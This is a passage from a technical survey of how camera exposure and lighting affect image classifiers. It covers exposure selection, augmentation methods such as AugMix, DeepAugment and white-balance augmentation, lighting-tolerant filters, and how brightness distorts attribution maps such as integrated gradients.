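With auto exposure, a small classifier on the phone was right on 50.0 per cent of the laps. Choi and colleagues replaced auto exposure with a fixed rule that shortens the shutter time when the motion sensors detect faster movement and raises the ISO to compensate. Accuracy rose to 77.8 per cent, although the rule does not use the classifier's output. They then added a controller that learned small corrections to the rule, using a reward weighted 90 per cent on confidence and 10 per cent on sharpness. This raised accuracy to 80.3 per cent, or ten more correct laps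 out of 400. In a separate learning test in bright light, the controller brought only marginal gains.

Auto exposure worked poorly for the classifier here, mainly because it caused motion blur, which people also dislike. The experiment therefore gives little support to the idea that classifiers need pictures that look wrong to people. Choi and colleagues also say raw confidence is often too high and call for better measures of reliability.

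### Voting across exposures

If one confident error can decide the answer, an obvious remedy is to let several exposures vote. Im, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement Plasticity*, do this with the vision-language model CLIP. Their method also replaces confidence in the first round of selection. It measures how closely the network's features for a photograph resemble its features for ordinary ImageNet pictures:

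$$S_i=-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big(\|\mu_{i,l}-\mu_{s,l}\|^2+\|\sigma^2_{i,l}-\sigma^2_{s,l}\|^2\Big)$$

Here $\mu_{i,l}$ and $\sigma^2_{i,l}$ are the mean and variance of the features of exposure $i$ in layer $l$, and $\mu_{s,l}$ and $\sigma^2_{s,l}$ are the same quantities for ImageNet. A score closer to zero means a closer match. Im and colleagues use the first three layers. They had found that when Lens chose a photograph that CLIP misclassified, that photograph's features were often unusually far from the ImageNet values.

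The software makes 63 randomly cropped or mirrored copies of each photograph and keeps the five exposures with the best scores, which leaves 320 versions of the scene, counting the originals. It discards all but the 3 per cent with the lowest entropy, about nine versions, and counts the predicted class of each as one vote.

The full method scored 87.85 per cent on ImageNet-ES and 67.28 per cent on ImageNet-ES Diverse. The best methods that adapted CLIP to automatically exposed photographs, without retaking them, scored 58.17 and 41.70 per cent. Digitally varying the brightness and colour of those photographs mostly lowered accuracy, as expected if the camera had already lost the detail.

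Im and colleagues also compared the ingredients separately:

| Exposures in the vote | Chosen by | ImageNet-ES | ImageNet-ES Diverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | confidence | 84.30% | 65.05% |
| 1 | similarity to ImageNet | 85.45% | 65.33% |
| 5 | confidence | 86.95% | 66.78% |
| 5 | similarity to ImageNet | 87.85% | 67.28% |
| 27 | no selection | 87.25% | 66.37% |

Using five exposures instead of one helped more than replacing confidence with similarity. Even without selecting exposures, the vote came within a point of the full method. Confidence still has a role because the entropy filter keeps only the versions the network is most confident about.

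The similarity score is also sensitive to how it is computed. When Im and colleagues used all twelve layers instead of the first three, accuracy on the prints fell from 67.28 to 18.22 per cent. In a test with plain CLIP, they took the reference values from LAION, a large collection of web pictures, instead of ImageNet. The method then scored 82.45 per cent on ImageNet-ES, the same as Lens, though it still beat Lens by nearly 3 points on the prints. The method also needs several photographs of a still scene, and both datasets are the studio recaptures that favour Lens over auto exposure. It has not yet been tested on set-ups like those of Yuan and colleagues.

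Kim and colleagues instead train a small network to predict which exposure will cause the least error. Their task is estimating distances from a single picture, so they could use a depth camera to measure the error on every training photograph. In new arrangements of objects, the predictions for one depth network had a correlation of 0.95 with the extra error caused by a poor exposure, compared with 0.31 and −0.14 for two measures of the depth network's own uncertainty. On a moving robot, the full system reduced the average error by 14.6 per cent compared with auto exposure.

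Training a similar predictor for classifiers would require labelled photographs of the same scenes at many exposures. The validation half of ImageNet-ES has these, but a predictor trained on photographs from one studio could learn the peculiarities of its screen, lamps and camera. It would therefore need testing on photographs from another studio.

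## What training on altered images teaches a classifier about light

Augmentation prepares a classifier for bad photographs by training it on altered copies of good ones, whereas choosing among exposures changes the photograph to suit the classifier. Augmentation adds no work once the classifier is in use and needs no control over the camera, which helps explain its popularity. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), a paper on making networks tolerate damaged pictures, calls it a dominant direction of research. It is harder to apply to light because the usual alterations start from finished files, and a darkened file differs in several ways from a photograph taken in the dark.

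### An average over altered copies

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights $\theta$ until the average loss over $N$ labelled pictures is small. Augmentation averages over altered copies as well:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}_{t\sim p}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(t(x_i)),\,y_i\big)\Big]$$

Here $t$ is a random alteration, such as darkening by some factor, $p$ is the distribution it is drawn from, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over draws of $t$. Every altered copy keeps the label $y_i$ of its original, which is correct only if no alteration changes the right answer.

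A network is invariant to a set of alterations if $f_\theta(t(x))=f_\theta(x)$ for every alteration $t$ in the set. A low average loss doesn't guarantee this. A network that gives "teapot" a probability of 0.95 for a photo of a teapot in normal light and 0.60 for a darkened copy classifies both correctly, but its output still depends on the light. Invariance alone doesn't make a classifier useful either, since a network that gives the same output for every image is also invariant.

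A network can also do well on altered pictures by learning each condition separately. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) trained networks on a mixture of pictures with motion blur and pictures with impulse noise (scattered extreme pixels), then tested them on noisy pictures. The error stayed low until almost none of the training pictures were noisy. Their explanation is that networks can often memorise rare training examples. Good accuracy at the brightness levels used in training is therefore weak evidence of good accuracy outside that range.

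### Colour jitter, AugMix and DeepAugment

Colour jitter is the simplest augmentation for light. One version represents each pixel by its hue, saturation and value, then adds a random shift to the hue and multiplies the other two by random factors. Another adds a separate random number to each of the red, green and blue channels. Training recipes often combine jitter with posterising, which reduces the number of tones, and with solarising.

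AugMix, which Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019) introduced, produces more varied copies without letting them drift too far from the original:

1. Choose between one and three simple operations at random, such as rotating, shifting or posterising, and apply them one after another.
2. Repeat this, by default, until there are three separately altered versions of the picture.
3. Average the three versions pixel by pixel, with random weights $w_1$, $w_2$, $w_3$ that add up to 1.
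4. Blend the result with the original, using another random weight $m$ between 0 and 1.

$$x_{\text{augmix}}=m\,x+(1-m)\sum_{j=1}^{3}w_j\,\mathrm{chain}_j(x)$$

Training then adds a penalty for inconsistency. For each picture, the software makes two AugMix copies and compares the network's probabilities for the original and both copies, $p_0$, $p_1$ and $p_2$, with their average $M$:

$$\mathrm{JS}=\tfrac13\big(\mathrm{KL}[p_0\,\|\,M]+\mathrm{KL}[p_1\,\|\,M]+\mathrm{KL}[p_2\,\|\,M]\big)$$

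KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If a two-class network gives "teapot" a probability of 0.9 on the original image and 0.6 on each of the two altered copies, the penalty is about 0.054. It falls to zero when all three predictions match. Unlike plain augmentation, AugMix therefore directly penalizes predictions that change when the image is altered.

Hendrycks and colleagues also measured whether predictions became steadier. They used short videos in which a picture changes gradually, for instance by getting brighter, and counted how often the predicted class changed from one frame to the next. On ImageNet pictures, AugMix reduced this rate from 57.2 to 37.4 per cent of AlexNet's. These figures average ten kinds of change, so they don't show how much steadier the network became under brightening alone.

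*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) introduced DeepAugment, which alters pictures by passing them through deliberately damaged neural networks. These are networks that output pictures, such as ones that sharpen or compress images. The software sets some of a network's weights to zero, flips their signs or rearranges them, and also disturbs the signals inside the network as a picture passes through. The output still shows the object, but with strange textures and colours. The published code draws new damaged weights for about one picture in 20.

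With both methods, a ResNet-50 did better on all 15 kinds of damage in ImageNet-C. The table gives some of the errors as a percentage of AlexNet's error on the same damage.

| Damage | Plain ResNet-50 | With DeepAugment and AugMix |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 80 | 46 |
| Pixelation | 77 | 43 |
| Contrast | 71 | 48 |
| Fog | 66 | 54 |
| Brightness | 57 | 52 |

With AugMix, performance improved least on brightness out of the 15 kinds of damage in ImageNet-C. Networks already handled brightness better than the others, so there was less to gain. AugMix also deliberately leaves out brightness, contrast and colour edits to keep its training operations separate from those in ImageNet-C. That omission can't fully explain the small gain, because performance on contrast improved by 23 points without any contrast edits in AugMix. Whatever the reason, a large average gain on ImageNet-C is little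 evidence that a classifier handles exposure better.

### What an edited file leaves out

Let $X$ be the light from a point in the scene, scaled so the sensor saturates at 1, and let $T$ be the tone curve and the rounding to 8 bits. A camera that changes its exposure by a factor $r$ records the first expression below. An augmentation program that multiplies the finished file by $a$ produces the second.

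$$\text{camera: } T\big(\min(rX+N_r,\,1)\big)\qquad\qquad \text{edit: } \min\big(a\,T(\min(X+N_1,\,1)),\,1\big)$$

Darkened image files differ most visibly from real short exposures in the highlights. Suppose two points outside a window have brightness values of 1.2 and 1.6 at the original exposure, and the file can store values only up to 1. At half the exposure, the camera records 0.6 and 0.8, so the view outside is visible. In the original file both points are stored as 1, so darkening it turns the window into a flat grey patch. A network trained on such copies learns from dark pictures with blank windows, while real short exposures tend to show more detail there.

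The noise terms $N_r$ and $N_1$ differ as well, because darkening a file shrinks its noise along with the signal. The edit also lacks the motion blur and shallow depth of field that some camera settings cause.

Baek and colleagues took an already trained ResNet-50 and fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on the 1,000 ImageNet pictures used to make the validation half of ImageNet-ES. They used several training recipes, all of which included cropping, resizing and flipping. The other edits were either basic (colour jitter, solarising and posterising) or advanced (DeepAugment and AugMix). Three recipes replaced half of the training pictures with real photographs from the validation half, leaving out those too distorted to identify.

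| Added to cropping and flipping | Originals | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.8% | 51.0% | 49.6% |
| Basic edits | 85.8% | 51.7% | 50.4% |
| Basic and advanced edits | 85.5% | 57.4% | 49.1% |
| Real captures | 86.0% | 51.8% | 55.8% |
| Real captures and basic edits | 85.8% | 51.4% | 54.5% |
| Real captures, basic and advanced edits | 84.0% | 57.9% | 53.7% |

The advanced edits raised accuracy on edited pictures by about 6 points but did not improve it on real captures. Baek and colleagues call the result on real captures a degradation, but a drop of half a point from the simplest recipe is too small to show harm, especially after fine-tuning on so few pictures. The gain from training on real captures is more convincing, at 4 to 6 points in each of the three comparisons.

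The network could have learned from those captures to cope with noise and poor exposure, or with the look of the particular screen used. The training and test photographs show different pictures, but they come from the same studio, screen and camera, at similar settings. The network's accuracy on ImageNet-C rose by less than a point, so little of the benefit carried over to synthetic damage. Photographs from a second studio would help separate the two explanations.

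### A ready-made network that did much better

Another result in the same study seems to contradict the fine-tuning experiment. Baek and colleagues also tested an existing ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix. On the real captures, it averaged 61.4 per cent across the manual settings, compared with 50.2 per cent for the plain ResNet-50. Under auto exposure, it scored 53.3 per cent and the plain model scored 32.2 per cent.

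The most obvious difference is the scale of training. The standard ImageNet training set has 1,281,167 pictures, roughly 1,300 times as many as the fine-tuning experiment used. Training on a thousand pictures with strange textures may teach a network little beyond those pictures, whereas training on a million could change which features it relies on. Nobody has tested this directly by repeating the fine-tuning with increasing numbers of pictures.

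The ready-made network may also have been trained on more data. Baek and colleagues list it as pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which has about 14 million pictures, and the plain network as trained on ordinary ImageNet. If that is right, the 11-point lead combines the effects of augmentation and more data. But they took the ready-made network from the release that accompanied *The Many Faces of Robustness*, where Hendrycks and colleagues list the model pretrained on ImageNet-21K separately from the one trained with DeepAugment and AugMix. The ImageNet-21K label may therefore be a mistake.

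The two results can both be true, because heavy augmentation throughout training probably helps with real photographs, while a little of it at the end does not. Neither experiment shows that the benefit has to do with light.

### Light or lost detail?

Yuan and colleagues photographed 20 printed pictures in several ways and tested both the plain ResNet-50 and the version trained on altered images, so we can compare the two.

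| Set-up | Auto exposure, plain | Auto exposure, augmented | Manual average, plain | Manual average, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small print, wide view | 20.00% | 64.33% | 14.81% | 33.11% |
| Small print, zoomed in | 30.00% | 61.00% | 16.56% | 40.33% |
| Large print, wide view | 70.00% | 71.00% | 39.81% | 48.30% |
| Large print, zoomed in | 71.33% | 71.67% | 40.96% | 49.52% |

With auto exposure and a wide view, the augmented network scored 44 points higher on small prints but only one point higher on large ones, a difference of three photographs out of 300. The lamp and the exposure method were the same for both sizes, but the small prints looked less sharp and showed more printing artefacts. Most of the lead under auto exposure must therefore come from tolerating lost detail, which fits the large gain on pixelated pictures in ImageNet-C.

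Augmentation did reduce the damage done by poor manual camera settings, by about 7 points. With the same large prints in the wide view, switching from auto exposure to the average manual setting lowered accuracy by 30 points for the plain network and 23 for the augmented one. Some of that difference may be tolerance for noise, since the highest ISO setting was 16,000 and both augmentation methods together nearly halved the error on Gaussian noise. Tolerance for noise is useful in dim light, where photographs are noisier, but it would not help with a clipped highlight.

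The sample is only twenty pictures, so other pictures could give different margins. Still, a gap that shrinks from 44 points to one is hard to attribute to chance.

### Why resemblance matters

Mintun and colleagues proposed a general explanation, which is that augmentation helps most with damage that looks like the augmented pictures. They measured resemblance with a neural network trained only with standard augmentation. For an alteration $a$, let $\phi(a)$ be the average change it causes in the network's last hidden layer. The distance from an augmentation method, represented by a large random sample $A$ of its alterations, to a kind of damage $c$ is then

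$$d=\min_{a\in A}\ \big\|\phi(a)-\bar\phi(c)\big\|$$

where $\bar\phi(c)$ is the average over many examples of the damage. The formula uses the closest alteration in the sample, because a few similar examples are often enough.

They then formed all 512 combinations of nine simple operations, trained a network with each, and tested the networks on damaged CIFAR-10 pictures. For 12 of 15 kinds of damage, networks with a smaller distance tended to make fewer errors, with a rank correlation above 0.6. For example, overlaying shifted copies of a picture looks much like motion blur, so training on shifts reduced errors on blurred pictures.

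Brightness was an exception, with a poor correlation. Mintun and colleagues suggest that brightness is a single simple property that varies greatly between pictures, so their network's features may represent it badly. A designer therefore can't use their measure to choose an augmentation for exposure, even if the principle holds there too.

Mintun and colleagues also built a new benchmark from ten kinds of damage that look unlike those in ImageNet-C, such as sparkles and wavy patterns. They adjusted its strength so that a network with standard augmentation had similar error rates on both, 58.1 per cent on ImageNet-C and 57.7 per cent on the new benchmark. The network with DeepAugment and AugMix had error rates of 41.0 and 48.3 per cent, so its advantage shrank from 17.1 to 9.4 percentage points. Five models that owed their robustness mainly to other things showed no consistent drop, so the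 new benchmark wasn't simply harder. Mintun and colleagues mention glare as an example of important damage that might look unlike everything in a benchmark.

When a designer knows what will go wrong, it helps to train a classifier on images that resemble those failures. Atif, Ceccarelli and colleagues (2023), in *Tolerate Failures of the Visual Camera With Robust Image Classifiers*, trained traffic-sign classifiers on 13 simulated camera failures, including eight brightness levels from very dark to almost white. The new classifiers did far better on altered pictures and also improved on clean ones. On the largest of three datasets, errors on clean pictures fell from 82 in 12,570 to none.

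The test pictures contained the same simulated failures as the training pictures, so the experiment shows how well training can prepare a network for failures known in advance. The clean result could also be due to the larger amount of training. Each original picture came with 103 altered versions, and both kinds of classifier went through their training set ten times, so the augmented classifiers processed about 104 times as many examples.

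### Colour casts from a wrong white balance

Copying a camera error accurately can matter a lot, as work on white balance shows. In *What Else Can Fool Deep Learning?*, Afifi and Brown (2019) changed ImageNet's validation pictures to look as if the camera had assumed the wrong colour of light. Six well-known networks lost between 10 and 11 percentage points of accuracy. Photographers usually throw such pictures away, so web collections contain few of them and the networks had seen hardly any in training.

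Colour jitter doesn't reproduce white balance errors well. The tone curve and other adjustments that follow white balance can mix the channels, so a wrong correction is no longer a simple gain for each channel in the finished file. Jitter can also produce colours that rarely occur, such as green skin.

Afifi and Brown therefore learned the changes from examples. They had 1,797 correctly balanced pictures, each with ten versions made from the same sensor data, using five colour temperatures and two camera styles. For each version, they fitted a matrix that turns the correct colours into the altered ones. The matrix acts on nine numbers for each pixel instead of three:

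$$\varphi(R,G,B)=(R,\ G,\ B,\ RG,\ RB,\ GB,\ R^2,\ G^2,\ B^2)$$

The squares let the change bend the scale, and the products let it depend on combinations of channels. To alter a new picture, the software finds the 25 stored pictures with the most similar colours, averages their matrices with more weight on the closest matches, and applies the result:

$$\hat I_t=\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{25}\alpha_j M_j\Big)\,\varphi(I)$$

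To test this without relying on their own simulation, the researchers processed 518 RAW photographs with realistic white-balance settings, producing 15,098 test pictures of CIFAR-10 classes. The table shows AlexNet's accuracy after different kinds of training.

| Training pictures | Automatic white balance | Varied white balance |
|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 79.2% | 73.4% |
| Plus hue, saturation and value jitter | 79.0% | 77.1% |
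| Plus red, green and blue jitter | 79.1% | 77.9% |
| Plus white-balance augmentation | 79.9% | 78.8% |

The realistic augmentation produced the largest gain, 5.4 points, but crude jitter of the three colour channels produced 4.5. With a smaller network, the realistic version led the same jitter by 2.1 points. Training evidently helps even when it doesn't copy a wrong colour cast exactly, although a more accurate copy helps more.

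Correcting the pictures is an alternative to retraining. When Afifi and Brown ran the test pictures through a program that repairs white balance, the accuracy of the AlexNet trained only on originals rose from 73.4 to 77.2 per cent. This works because most colour casts leave enough information in the file to correct them.

Colour augmentation can reduce accuracy on unaltered pictures. On CIFAR-100, AlexNet's accuracy on these pictures fell from 76.8 to 73.5 per cent with white-balance augmentation and to about 72 per cent with either kind of jitter. Colour may help to separate some of the dataset's 100 classes. The networks also trained for a fixed number of steps, so each original appeared less often when the training data was augmented.

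### Altering the sensor data instead

To avoid editing a finished file, a program can alter the RAW data and convert it afterwards. It scales the linear values, adds the noise a real sensor would have at the new light level, clips the result, and then applies the tone curve. *Making the Discrete Continuous* (2026) takes a similar approach, reducing the light in RAW photographs to test person detectors at finely spaced light levels. According to the paper, earlier work had made such changes only to finished files, without a full model of both photon noise and electronic noise.

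*RAWild* simulates different cameras, lamps and exposures. It draws the exposure factor evenly in stops, so that halving the light is as likely as doubling it. Drawing the factor itself evenly between ¼ and 4 would make most training copies too bright and few dark, because four fifths of the values in that range are above 1.

Cui, Yang and Harada (2025) report in *RAW-Adapter* that augmenting RAW data made their system more robust under conditions absent from training. The main obstacle they describe is a shortage of labelled RAW images. Two common datasets contain 4,259 and 2,230 images, compared with more than a million in ImageNet. Networks trained on RAW data alone perform much worse than those pretrained on ordinary photographs. Software can estimate RAW data from finished image files, but it cannot recover clipped highlights.

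All three papers deal with locating objects or labelling regions. It is still unclear whether an ordinary classifier gains more from altered RAW data than from colour jitter. The white-balance results suggest that the difference could be modest for changes that don't lose information.

### What happens to confidence

Augmentation changes a classifier's confidence as well as its accuracy. High confidence on a damaged picture is reasonable if the answer is still right. Hendrycks and colleagues found that AugMix lowered calibration error on both clean and damaged CIFAR-10 pictures. With a ResNeXt network, it also cut the error rate on damaged pictures from 27.5 to 10.9 per cent.

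It is less reasonable when the damage has removed the object. Suppose a training program brightens pictures until some are completely white. The network minimizes its average loss on those copies by giving the constant answer described earlier, in which each class's probability equals its share of the labels. With many equally common classes, plain augmentation would therefore teach the network to give every class the same low probability when the image is blank, which is the correct behaviour.

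AugMix's consistency penalty penalizes differences between the classifier's probabilities for an original image and its altered copies. If a copy were so overexposed that it was entirely white, the penalty would push confidence up on that copy and down on the clear original. The published version of AugMix avoids this problem by leaving out brightness edits and blending each copy with its original. Anyone who adds strong exposure changes should limit their range or exempt ruined copies from the penalty.

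### Building tolerance into the network

A network can be built with filters that ignore some changes to an image, instead of learning to ignore them from altered images. Babaiee, Hasani and colleagues (2021) copied two kinds of filter from the eye in *On-Off Center-Surround Receptive Fields for Accurate and Robust Image Classification*. An on-centre filter gives positive weights to pixels in the middle of a small patch and negative weights to those around them. An off-centre filter has the opposite signs.

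The positive weights add up to 1 and the negative ones to −1, so a brightness offset cancels, as in the simple edge filter described earlier. Changing the exposure still changes the filter's response, and clipping can remove that response.

Babaiee and colleagues add these responses to those of ordinary learned filters, which remain sensitive to brightness, so the design encourages the network to use local contrast but does not guarantee that it will. They tested it on NORB, a collection of small photographs of solid objects from five categories under six lighting conditions. They trained each network only on images taken under one of these conditions, Light 0.

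| Test lighting | Plain network | With batch normalisation | On-centre type only | On- and off-centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light 0 (as in training) | 88.4% | 89.2% | 91.0% | 93.3% |
| Light 1 | 82.2% | 84.0% | 90.6% | 90.9% |
| Light 2 | 46.4% | 37.4% | 62.5% | 56.7% |
| Light 3 | 86.2% | 87.3% | 87.3% | 91.2% |
| Light 4 | 58.8% | 56.2% | 61.8% | 61.9% |
| Light 5 | 79.5% | 78.9% | 81.6% | 88.2% |

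The full design beat the plain network under every light. Much of its lead came from better recognition in general, because it also led by 4.9 points under the light it had trained on. Averaged over the five new lights, the plain network lost 17.8 points and the full design lost 15.5, so the full design was only slightly more tolerant of new lighting. An earlier design with a single type of centre-surround filter lost 14.2 points. Lights 2 and 4 remained hard for every network, which suggests they changed more than overall brightness.

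The same filters also made a large difference on digits with reversed tones. After training on black digits on a white background, the plain network recognised 29.0 per cent of the reversed digits, while the full design recognised 93.9 per cent. Reversing the tones swaps the roles of on-centre and off-centre filters, so the design suits this test almost perfectly. Exposure errors never reverse tones, so the lighting results are a better guide to how the filters help with changes in light.

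### Updating the normalisation in use

Batch normalisation, which appears in the table, standardises each feature inside a network by subtracting a mean $\mu$ and dividing by a spread $\sigma$, then applies a learned scale and offset. During training, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are calculated from a small batch of pictures. After training, the network uses fixed values estimated from the training data, so the normalisation can't adjust to new light. Under Light 2, the network with batch normalisation was 9 points less accurate than the plain one, although its results varied widely between runs.

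Updating the statistics means recomputing $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from the new pictures. Suppose a feature had a mean of 2 and a spread of 1 in training, and dim light halves it everywhere, so a value of 3 becomes 1.5. Normalizing 1.5 with the old statistics gives −0.5, but normalizing it with the new mean of 1 and spread of 0.5 gives 1, the same as in good light. The weights stay the same, and the new pictures don't need labels.

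Mintun and colleagues cite 2020 work by Schneider and colleagues showing that updating a network's normalisation statistics can reduce errors on damaged pictures. In their own experiment, they updated only these statistics, using augmented pictures, and left the network's weights unchanged. How closely the augmentation resembled the damage still predicted the error. Some of what augmentation teaches may therefore be how to rescale features, which a network could also do after training.

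The method depends on which pictures are in the batch. If half are dark and half are bright, the new mean fits neither half. If a camera photographs snow all morning, the update will remove the whiteness of the snow as if it came from the light, much as standardising a picture removes the green of a lawn.

### When the light is part of the answer

Every method in this section treats changes in light as irrelevant to the label. In probabilities, augmentation assumes that

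$$P(y\mid t(x))=P(y\mid x)$$

Keeping an image's original label after changing its brightness is sensible for a teapot, as long as the teapot stays visible. But the label can become false if the classifier distinguishes day from night. If a program heavily darkens a photo of a daytime street, the copy may look like the same street at dusk, but it still carries the label "day".

Suppose day pictures have an average brightness of 0.6 and night pictures 0.2. If training multiplies each picture by a random factor between ¼ and 4, a day picture can end up at 0.2 and a night picture at 0.6, before any clipping. Brightness then loses most of its value as evidence of day or night, and the network has to rely on other signs, such as lit street lamps, long shadows or the colour of the sky. A consistency penalty strengthens this effect by penalising differences in the predicted probabilities when only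 the brightness changes.

Whether a classifier should learn to ignore brightness depends on the camera. Auto exposure lengthens the shutter time at night, so a night photograph may be nearly as bright as one taken at noon, and a classifier that relies on brightness to tell them apart will make mistakes. Brightness augmentation removes that shortcut. But with a surveillance camera that has fixed settings, the brightness of the image follows the brightness of the street, so ignoring it loses useful evidence.

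A designer could keep the evidence of how bright a scene was by giving the classifier the camera settings along with the picture. If two photographs taken at the same aperture and ISO have the same average brightness, but one was exposed for 1/4 of a second and the other for 1/1,000 of a second, the first scene was about 250 times darker.

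## How brightness enters attribution maps

Accuracy shows whether a classifier still works under different lighting, but not which parts of the image it uses. Attribution maps are meant to show this. A map is faithful if the pixels it marks as important are the ones that change the network's output. Faithfulness is hard to judge when the lighting changes, because several methods multiply a pixel's influence by its brightness. The map can therefore change with the exposure even if the network weighs every pixel as before.

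### Five ways to share out a score

Let $f(x)$ be the score, usually the logit, that a network gives one class for a picture $x$, and let $x_i$ be a single pixel value. The simplest map is the plain gradient:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

It measures sensitivity. A gradient of 2 means that raising the pixel by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.02.

Input times gradient multiplies this by the pixel's own value:

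$$x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

The attribution maps here are meant to measure how much each pixel contributes to the classifier's score. In a linear model, where the score is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, each pixel contributes exactly its weight times its value.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), compares the picture with a baseline image $x'$. The method fades from the baseline to the picture in a straight line, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the difference between the two pixels:

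$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The attribution values add up to $f(x)-f(x')$, the difference between the picture's score and the baseline's. This property is called completeness, and it means that each value is one pixel's share of that difference.

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, split up the score itself. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts at the output and works backwards. It divides the relevance $R_j$ of each unit among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each supplied:

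$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k x_k w_{kj}+\varepsilon s_j}\,R_j$$

Here $x_i$ is the output of unit $i$ (or a pixel value, in the first layer), $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the connection, $s_j$ is the sign of the sum, and $\varepsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. The method has many variants, some of which count only positive contributions.

*Grad-CAM* (2016) stays away from the pixels. It uses the last convolutional layer, where the feature map $A^k$ holds the output of filter $k$ at each position $(u,v)$:

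$$\alpha_k=\frac1Z\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{uv}},\qquad M_{uv}=\max\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k A^k_{uv},\,0\Big)$$

$Z$ is the number of positions. The result is a coarse map of the regions that raise the score. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) object that this method explains only the end of the network and treats everything earlier as preprocessing, which is much easier than tracing a score back to the pixels. When they applied different methods at the same layer, some of the apparent differences in quality disappeared.

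### Two pixels and three baselines

A toy network has two input pixels, $a$ and $b$, and computes the score $f=2a-b$. Both pixels start at 0.4, and doubling the exposure raises them to 0.8. The table gives the attribution of $a$, then that of $b$.

| Map | Original exposure | Doubled exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 2, −1 | 2, −1 |
| Input times gradient | 0.8, −0.4 | 1.6, −0.8 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline (0) | 0.8, −0.4 | 1.6, −0.8 |
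| Integrated gradients, mid-grey baseline (0.5) | −0.2, 0.1 | 0.6, −0.3 |
| Integrated gradients, white baseline (1) | −1.2, 0.6 | −0.4, 0.2 |

The LRP rule above gives the same numbers as input times gradient, because there is only one layer.

Four of the five maps change with exposure, even though the weights stay the same. With a black baseline, more light makes both contributions larger. With a white baseline, the signs are reversed and more light makes the contributions smaller. With a mid-grey baseline, the signs flip as the exposure passes the baseline. Someone who saw pixel $a$ turn from negative to positive might conclude that the network had begun to treat the pixel as evidence for the class, when the network had treated it that way all along.

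All of these values are calculated correctly. The white picture scores 1 and the original scores 0.4, and −1.2 and 0.6 add up to the difference of −0.6. Each baseline gives a different comparison, and users rarely want to know why a picture scores lower than a white one.

Rescaling the maps can hide the problem. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) drop the signs from each map and stretch its values to run from 0 to 1 before scoring it. That would make every map in the table identical, but only because the two pixels are equally bright. If $a$ is 0.2 and $b$ is 0.8, a black baseline gives 0.4 and −0.8, while a white one gives −1.6 and 0.2. Even without the signs, $b$ matters more with the black baseline and $a$ matters more with the white one.

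An offset does more harm than a gain here. Adding $o$ to every pixel turns input times gradient into

$$(x_i+o)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}=x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}+o\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

so the new map is the old one plus a copy of the plain gradient map. Rescaling can't remove that.

In a deep network, exposure can also change the gradients, which depend on which units are on. A change of exposure can switch units on or off by moving them across the thresholds set by their biases. A faithful map should then change, because the network's computation has changed. For example, the edge filter described earlier outputs zero when the exposure halves or doubles. Grad-CAM multiplies each filter's weight by its output, so the edge would correctly disappear from the map in both cases, since the filter no longer detects it. A changed map alone isn't enough to tell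 whether the computation has changed or only the multiplier.

### Pixels that match the baseline

In integrated gradients, a pixel that equals the baseline always receives zero attribution, however strongly the network depends on it. Suppose a score is $1-x$, where $x$ is a pixel's brightness, so the score increases as the pixel gets darker, as it might in a detector of black tyres. A black pixel produces the full score of 1. Its attribution is $(0-0)\times(-1)=0$ with a black baseline and $(0-1)\times(-1)=1$ with a white one. Checking completeness doesn't reveal the problem, because the image and the black baseline have the same score, so the attributions should sum to zero.

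When integrated gradients uses a black baseline, shadows that underexposure has reduced to zero disappear from the attribution map, whether or not the network uses them. A white baseline does the same to clipped highlights. If a network misclassifies a washed-out street as snow, a white baseline assigns zero attribution to the blown-out area. A black baseline multiplies the average gradient in blown-out areas by the largest possible value, so an overexposed sky can stand out in the map even where that gradient is modest.

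*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* suggests a black image as the baseline for pictures and notes that for most networks one can find a baseline whose score is near zero. With such a baseline, the attributions add up to nearly the whole score, as *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) explains. But black, white and grey images may all score near zero for "teapot", so a near-zero score isn't enough to decide which baseline to use.

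A baseline of zeros is black only if the network receives black as zero. After the usual fixed normalisation, zero is the average colour of the training pictures. *AtomEx* (Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) uses a baseline of zeros for a network of this kind and correctly describes it as the mean colour. Input times gradient has the same implicit reference point when it is computed from normalised values, so a pixel of average colour gets an attribution of zero.

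### Two networks with identical answers

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, built a case in which the network can't be responsible for any change in the map. They trained a small network on the MNIST digits, with black stored as 0 and white as 1. Then they subtracted 1 from every pixel, which makes black −1 and white 0, and gave a second network the same weights but different biases in the first layer. If $m$ is the shift, the new bias and its effect are

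$$b_2=b_1-w^{\top}m,\qquad w^{\top}(x+m)+b_2=w^{\top}x+b_1$$

Every unit therefore computes the same value in both networks. The outputs and gradients match for every digit, and both networks are right 98.3 per cent of the time. An attribution method that depends only on how the network uses the picture should give the same map for both networks.

| Method | Same map for both networks? |
|---|---|
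| Plain gradient | yes |
| Guided backpropagation | yes |
| Input times gradient | no |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zeros | no |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | yes |
| LRP | no |
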